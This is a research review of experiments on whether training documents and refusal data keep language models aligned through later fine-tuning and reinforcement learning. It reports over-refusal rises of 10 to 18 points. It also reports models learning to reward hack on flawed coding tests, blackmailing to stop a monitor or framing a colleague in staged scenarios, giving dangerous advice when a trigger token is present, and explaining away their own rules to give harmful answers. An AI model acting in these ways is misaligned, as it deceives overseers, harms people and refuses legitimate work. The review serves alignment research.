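The add-on that adjusts internal activity used directions nearly perpendicular to the one that distinguishes requests the model refuses from those it answers, so it apparently didn't work by strengthening an ordinary refusal response. The resistance may instead come from a broader change in how the model handles a conversation, which could explain why it held up better in long attacks than a simple push toward refusal.

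The advice chats demonstrate how an assistant should respond to a dilemma, while the stories mostly describe how an AI behaves. The paper doesn't report results for adapters trained on each separately, so its result can't be attributed to either demonstrations or descriptions. The stories made up almost 90% of the text, but Anthropic's experiments suggest that a few million tokens of good advice can have a large effect.

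Besides providing protection, the subtracted versions increased over-refusal by 10 to 18 points at the standard strength, about as much as a simple push toward refusal did. On one of the two collections, the increase ranged from 7 to 35 points across the three runs of the subtracted adapter. That adapter also lowered the score on a programming test from 46% to about 25%.

A model can therefore learn to refuse too much from text that contains no refusals. In the constitution chats, almost every user faces an ethical problem, so the model may have learned to expect one in harmless requests too. The handbook chats, in which people want help with everyday tasks, reduced over-refusal on average. Mixing in some of these chats might reduce over-refusal, but the handbook adapter's higher attack success rate suggests that doing so could also weaken protection against attacks.

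## What survives later training and harder tests

A developer who adds refusals or documents early in training needs their effect to last through later training and apply to situations the text didn't cover. So far the evidence is mildly encouraging. Tice and colleagues' examples of good behavior still lowered misalignment after post-training, and SafeLM's pretraining limited some of the damage from benign fine-tuning. But neither study included the long reinforcement learning now used to train reasoning models.

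### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

OpenAI started with a model that had been through ordinary pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, one of its small reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on about 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents (roughly 340 million tokens) in which AIs make good choices, and a second on the same amount of text about AIs that make bad choices. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems with checkable answers.

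The researchers deliberately left out safety training, which could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect, so nothing in post-training taught these models to refuse. The three models did about equally well on science and programming tests, so differences in general ability can't explain the results below.

| Tests | Good documents compared with bad | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
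| Scenario questions that matched the documents | Good clearly better | Good documents helped, bad ones hurt |
| Questions from a safety textbook | Good better, by less | Same order |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, good better on one, bad better on one | Both as good or better on every test |
| Agentic tests | Mixed | No significant difference on average |

The chat tests included compliance with OpenAI's model spec, deception in real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to elicit it, and a version of the blackmail scenario. In the agentic tests, models could secretly break rules or cheat on coding problems that have no honest solution. One chat test counted harmful advice, but none focused on refusing harmful requests.

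After reasoning training, the three models still scored in the expected order on questions close to the documents, although the gaps were smaller than in the original study and all three scored much higher. The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. The researchers' summary, that these effects tended to disappear after reasoning training, is broader than these detailed results.

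The model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being, but worse on blackmail. In the agentic tests, the model trained on good examples did best at avoiding collusion and falsified logs but worst at checking long documents.

The researchers aren't sure why the bad examples worked. They suggest that both sets of documents made alignment a more prominent concept in the model, whatever the AIs in them did. A model that can already recognize failures might then learn good behavior more efficiently during reinforcement learning. This explanation fits the chat results, where models trained on either set did at least as well as models trained on neither, but it doesn't fit the agentic results. Scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning. Outside the original questions, reinforcement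 learning affected scores more than the choice of documents did.

Another possibility is that documents about AI safety help a model recognize when someone is testing it. The researchers recommend that future work control for this and try earlier training, larger amounts of text and other kinds of text, including demonstrations of aligned behavior and of reasoning about a model spec. Their negative result covers only one collection of stories and reports among the many kinds of text a developer might add before post-training.

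### Anthropic's four snapshots

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the effects of training on documents survive reinforcement learning, and their result was more favorable. They prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line.

| Version | Documents about the constitution | Chat training before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic, mostly harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding |
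| 2 | Yes | The same generic data |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless behavior |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers to questions about the model's values |

All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that targeted harmlessness. The researchers chose these environments because they seemed the most likely to reduce misalignment, which made them a hard test of whether documents still added anything. Throughout the run, the researchers measured behavior in the staged scenarios, knowledge of the constitution, and results on a broader automated audit.

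The versions that started out more aligned kept their lead to the end. They misbehaved less and showed more of the actively good behavior that the audit measures. The version without documents also improved during reinforcement learning, but it didn't catch up.

The documents had a lasting benefit when the chat training was generic, as a comparison of versions 1 and 2 shows. Versions 3 and 4 show that high-quality chat data can add to that benefit. But no version had the high-quality chat data without the documents, so the experiment can't show whether a developer with good demonstrations still needs documents.

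Khursheed, Sosis and Roger made a version of that comparison in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026). They were training models to answer every request, including harmful ones, and wanted to avoid making them misaligned in other ways. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, they found no improvement from adding documents to chat training based on a constitution. The models trained on documents showed more conditional misalignment (misbehavior that appears only with certain kinds of prompt). This counts against the claim that documents always add something to good demonstrations, but it is weak evidence about refusals, since the goal was a model that doesn't refuse.

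### Why the two companies' results differ

OpenAI's documents mostly show invented AIs facing a single choice, such as a monitoring system called Astra deciding whether to be honest. Anthropic's describe Claude and the principles it should follow. Training requires less generalization when the text is about the assistant the model will become, and a principle covers more situations than a story about one decision. OpenAI's documents also explained why each AI acted as it did, but those reasons concerned particular choices in fictional settings, whereas Anthropic's constitution explains values that apply across many requests.

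The experiments differed even more in post-training. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems and included no safety training. If documents mainly help a model learn more from later safety training, OpenAI's experiment could not have shown that effect. Minder and colleagues' reflections likewise depended on post-training that expressed the same persona.

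Differences between the tests may also explain some of the disagreement. Anthropic relied heavily on blackmail and similar scenarios, and blackmail was the only chat test on which OpenAI's good documents led to better results than its bad ones. The two studies' findings on blackmail are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. The amount of text is a less likely explanation, since one of Anthropic's successful mixtures had just over 300 million tokens, about the same as OpenAI's.

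Baines and colleagues changed the training method but kept the same documents, which describe an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained the base model of a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 on documents about the charter, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished chat model. The later assignments fit both rules equally well, so nothing in them gave the model a reason to abandon the charter.

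After supervised fine-tuning on these assignments, the model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model could reason first, the documents had a moderate effect that shrank slightly over 256 steps of reinforcement learning. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

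The training method can therefore weaken a described behavior even when it doesn't reward the opposite. But the experiment didn't test whether reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness would have preserved the effect, and choosing crews has little to do with refusing a harmful request. So the result supports only part of the explanation for OpenAI's findings.

### Behavior that only the documents cover

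Even when an effect survives, it may not extend to behavior that post-training never demonstrates. In the same world, documents helped models follow two clauses that the fine-tuning examples left out. Baines and colleagues suspected that worked examples in the documents were partly responsible. When they replaced the documents containing examples of those two clauses with the same amount of general description, the benefit shrank in both models they tested.

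Another experiment used an invented programming language, Python 4, with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. Models were trained on documents about the language, then fine-tuned on solutions that used only four of its eight special rules. They got better at those four rules and worse at the other four at every model size tested.

Refusals could follow the same pattern. Suppose documents explain why an assistant should decline to forge prescriptions and write fake references, but safety tuning covers only forged prescriptions. The model might then become less likely to refuse requests for fake references. This is an analogy, and the charter results were better than the programming ones, but developers have reason to test harms that the documents cover and safety tuning doesn't.

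### Later training on harmless data

Later training other than reinforcement learning can also weaken what a model has learned. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-32B, released by Li, Wichers and colleagues, that had been trained to accept being replaced. One was trained only on demonstrations, and the other on documents and then demonstrations. They then trained both models further on ordinary instructions, with answers written by the original Qwen3-32B.

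They measured how often each model chose murder or leaked data in the email-agent scenarios. Write $m_0$ for the misalignment rate before the extra training, $m_t$ for the rate at some point during it, and $m_{\text{orig}}$ for the original model's rate. The share of the improvement that the model has lost is

$$\frac{m_t - m_0}{m_{\text{orig}} - m_0}$$

At its worst point, the model trained only on demonstrations had lost 88% of its improvement, while the model trained on documents first had lost 39%. If alignment training had lowered both models' rates from 50% to 10%, these losses would have raised them to about 45% and 26%.

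This is the clearest evidence that documents can make demonstrated behavior more durable, although each curve comes from a single run and neither measures refusal. It also shows the same kind of demonstrations with and without documents beforehand, a comparison missing from Anthropic's snapshots.

Like documents, the timing of other training data can help protect good behavior. The demonstrations, written by Claude, also lowered Qwen's score on a test of graduate-level science. De la Fuente and Conmy found that mixing Qwen's own answers to unrelated instructions into the training from the start restored most of the lost ability and kept misalignment low. Adding the same kind of harmless data afterwards restored the ability but eroded the good behavior. A developer using refusal dialogues could try the same mixture.

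### When the model learns to cheat

*Shallow Beliefs* first trained Llama on the documents that presented reward hacking as useful, which were meant to make the behavior harmless. It then taught Llama to reward hack through reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, where cheating was the way to earn a reward.

Before this, they checked whether the model had accepted the documents' view of reward hacking, and by the usual measures of an implanted belief, it had. The model described reward hacking favorably in direct answers, applied the view to related tasks, and kept it in debates and when a prompt pushed the other way. It also judged examples of its own cheating more kindly than the original model did.

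The researchers then measured wider misalignment with an automated auditor and two staged scenarios. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in the other, it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. They averaged ten scores, with higher numbers meaning more misalignment. The four models that trained on the documents and learned to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five that learned to cheat without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

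The documents made the model learn to cheat faster, and made it more misaligned in the monitoring scenario even before reinforcement learning. Longer exposure to cheating doesn't seem to explain the final difference in misalignment, because both groups ended up cheating almost every time, and misalignment stopped rising once they did.

Similar content worked when the researchers put it in the prompt during training. Models told that reward hacking was acceptable learned to cheat, but in other situations they behaved about as well as models that never learned to cheat. Training on documents about the same idea didn't have this effect.

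Baines and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's statements and its actions. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favored the cheapest crew, the model mostly stopped following the charter. Its chat answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

### Adding an association or overriding one

*Shallow Beliefs* argues that its documents had to override a connection that pretraining had already established. Ordinary text presents cheating as a sign of bad character, so a model that learns to cheat may take on other bad traits. The paper suggests that 200 million tokens were too few to break this connection and may have strengthened it instead.

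To test the argument, the researchers wrote about 19,000 documents (59 million tokens) that made a new connection by describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat didn't normally change how the model answered ethical questions, and the documents alone didn't change it much either. But a model that trained on the documents and then learned to cheat gave answers based on consequences substantially more often.

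This positive control shows that documents can influence what a model learns from reinforcement learning. It doesn't prove that the difference between adding and overriding is what matters, because the two experiments also differed in subject and amount of text. The researchers acknowledge that the distinction is a simplification, and their main documents also tried to add a connection between reward hacking and helpfulness. They used one model, already tuned as an assistant, and trained only a small set of added weights.

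O'Brien and colleagues offer some support for the distinction. Their documents gave meaning to an invented token, which had no earlier associations to override. They then used reinforcement learning to reward dangerous advice whenever the prompt contained the token. Without protection, models trained this way became misaligned almost everywhere. With documents covering several kinds of unsafe behavior, misalignment stayed close to zero in every run when the token was absent. Instructing the model during training to give dangerous advice worked less consistently in this experiment, though it did better in a second one that also rewarded following formatting instructions.

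The boundary failed when prompts replaced the token with an ordinary word of similar meaning. In the version with supervised fine-tuning, this raised the rate of dangerous advice from 21% to as much as 51%. Adding documents didn't reliably help. Misalignment was lowest with about 300 million tokens of documents and higher with 1.8 billion, possibly because the model had seen so many examples of bad behavior that the condition attached to them had less effect.

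Refusal documents might be on the easier side of this distinction. Recent web text probably already links AI assistants with declining harmful requests, so documents about refusals would strengthen that link. Getting an assistant to answer a kind of question that assistants usually refuse would be harder. Nobody has tested either case in this way.

### Rewarding the model for breaking its rules

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) measured harmful answers directly. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a finished reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution with five rules. Three concerned harm, honesty and the gaming of evaluations. The other two were preferences for certain cheeses and for American companies, which made it easy to see how much the model had learned.

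In this "character training", the model trained first on documents about the rules, then on chats in which it followed them, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers consistent with the constitution. The trained model nearly always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. It also gave fewer harmful answers than the original model to requests written in a disguised style, though both models already refused the same requests when they were worded plainly.

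The researchers then rewarded helpful answers to disguised harmful requests while penalizing answers to plain ones. The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to new disguised requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models reached 60% in the same number of steps and had roughly caught up by step 120. When the researchers kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

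Documents and good chats delayed the loss of refusals but didn't prevent it once training rewarded harmful answers. A model whose character training left out the rule against harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly, so the delay wasn't specific to refusing.

The character-trained models also tended to reinterpret their rules. 92% of their harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% of the original model's. In the example that gave the paper its title, the reasoning was that a shiv was too minor a weapon to count. Reminding the models of their constitution didn't restore refusals to their earlier level.

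Some effects lasted better in behaviors that the later training didn't reward. After the models learned to answer disguised requests, they lied little more than before on an honesty test, while the original model's lying increased. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, character-trained models still learned to cheat at coding, but they cheated about half as often as the original model on a set of short writing tasks. The cheese preference mostly survived both kinds of training, while the preference for American companies often faded.

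All the character-trained models had trained on both documents and chats, so these results can't show which stage produced the effects that lasted. The reinforcement learning was also much harsher than usual, because half of each batch consisted of disguised prompts and the researchers intentionally rewarded harmful answers to them. Ordinary training is unlikely to reward harmful answers so consistently, though it might reward cheating by accident.

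Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether giving reasons made the rules more durable. One constitution listed the rules alone, another said the model must follow them because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from American interests. The models ended up about equally harmful and made excuses about equally often. This seems to contradict Li, Wichers and colleagues, who found that reasons reduced such reinterpretation.

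But the reasons given for refusing were weak. The third constitution said that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That doesn't explain what happens to a person who takes pills from a forged prescription. A better test would use a constitution that explains who gets hurt and how, then apply the same hostile training. It would also need several training runs for each constitution, since this study did only one run of each.

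### Practice without documents

Good behavior can also spread and persist without synthetic documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small share of realistic conversations to an OpenAI model's ordinary reinforcement learning, without first training it on synthetic documents. The conversations tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare, and the model earned rewards for showing them under pressure.

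On 44 of 53 other tests, which covered deception, cheating, harmful advice and more, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. Training these traits only in conversations about health also improved behavior in unrelated areas. This weakens the argument that practice teaches only the cases it includes, although the model practiced broad traits, not only refusals.

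The training also made the model more resistant to harmful prompts and fine-tuning. Prompts that told it to play a harmful character had less effect than on the comparison model, while prompts that asked for more helpful health advice worked equally well on both. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice degraded the model's medical answers only somewhat less than those of a model without the training, but it degraded the model's behavior in other areas far less.

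The fine-tuning result is less certain than the one with prompts because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some of the same protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues also rewarded replies that the model wrote itself, whereas refusal dialogues in pretraining show it replies written by another model. Their results therefore support practicing good behavior late in training more than they support adding refusals early.
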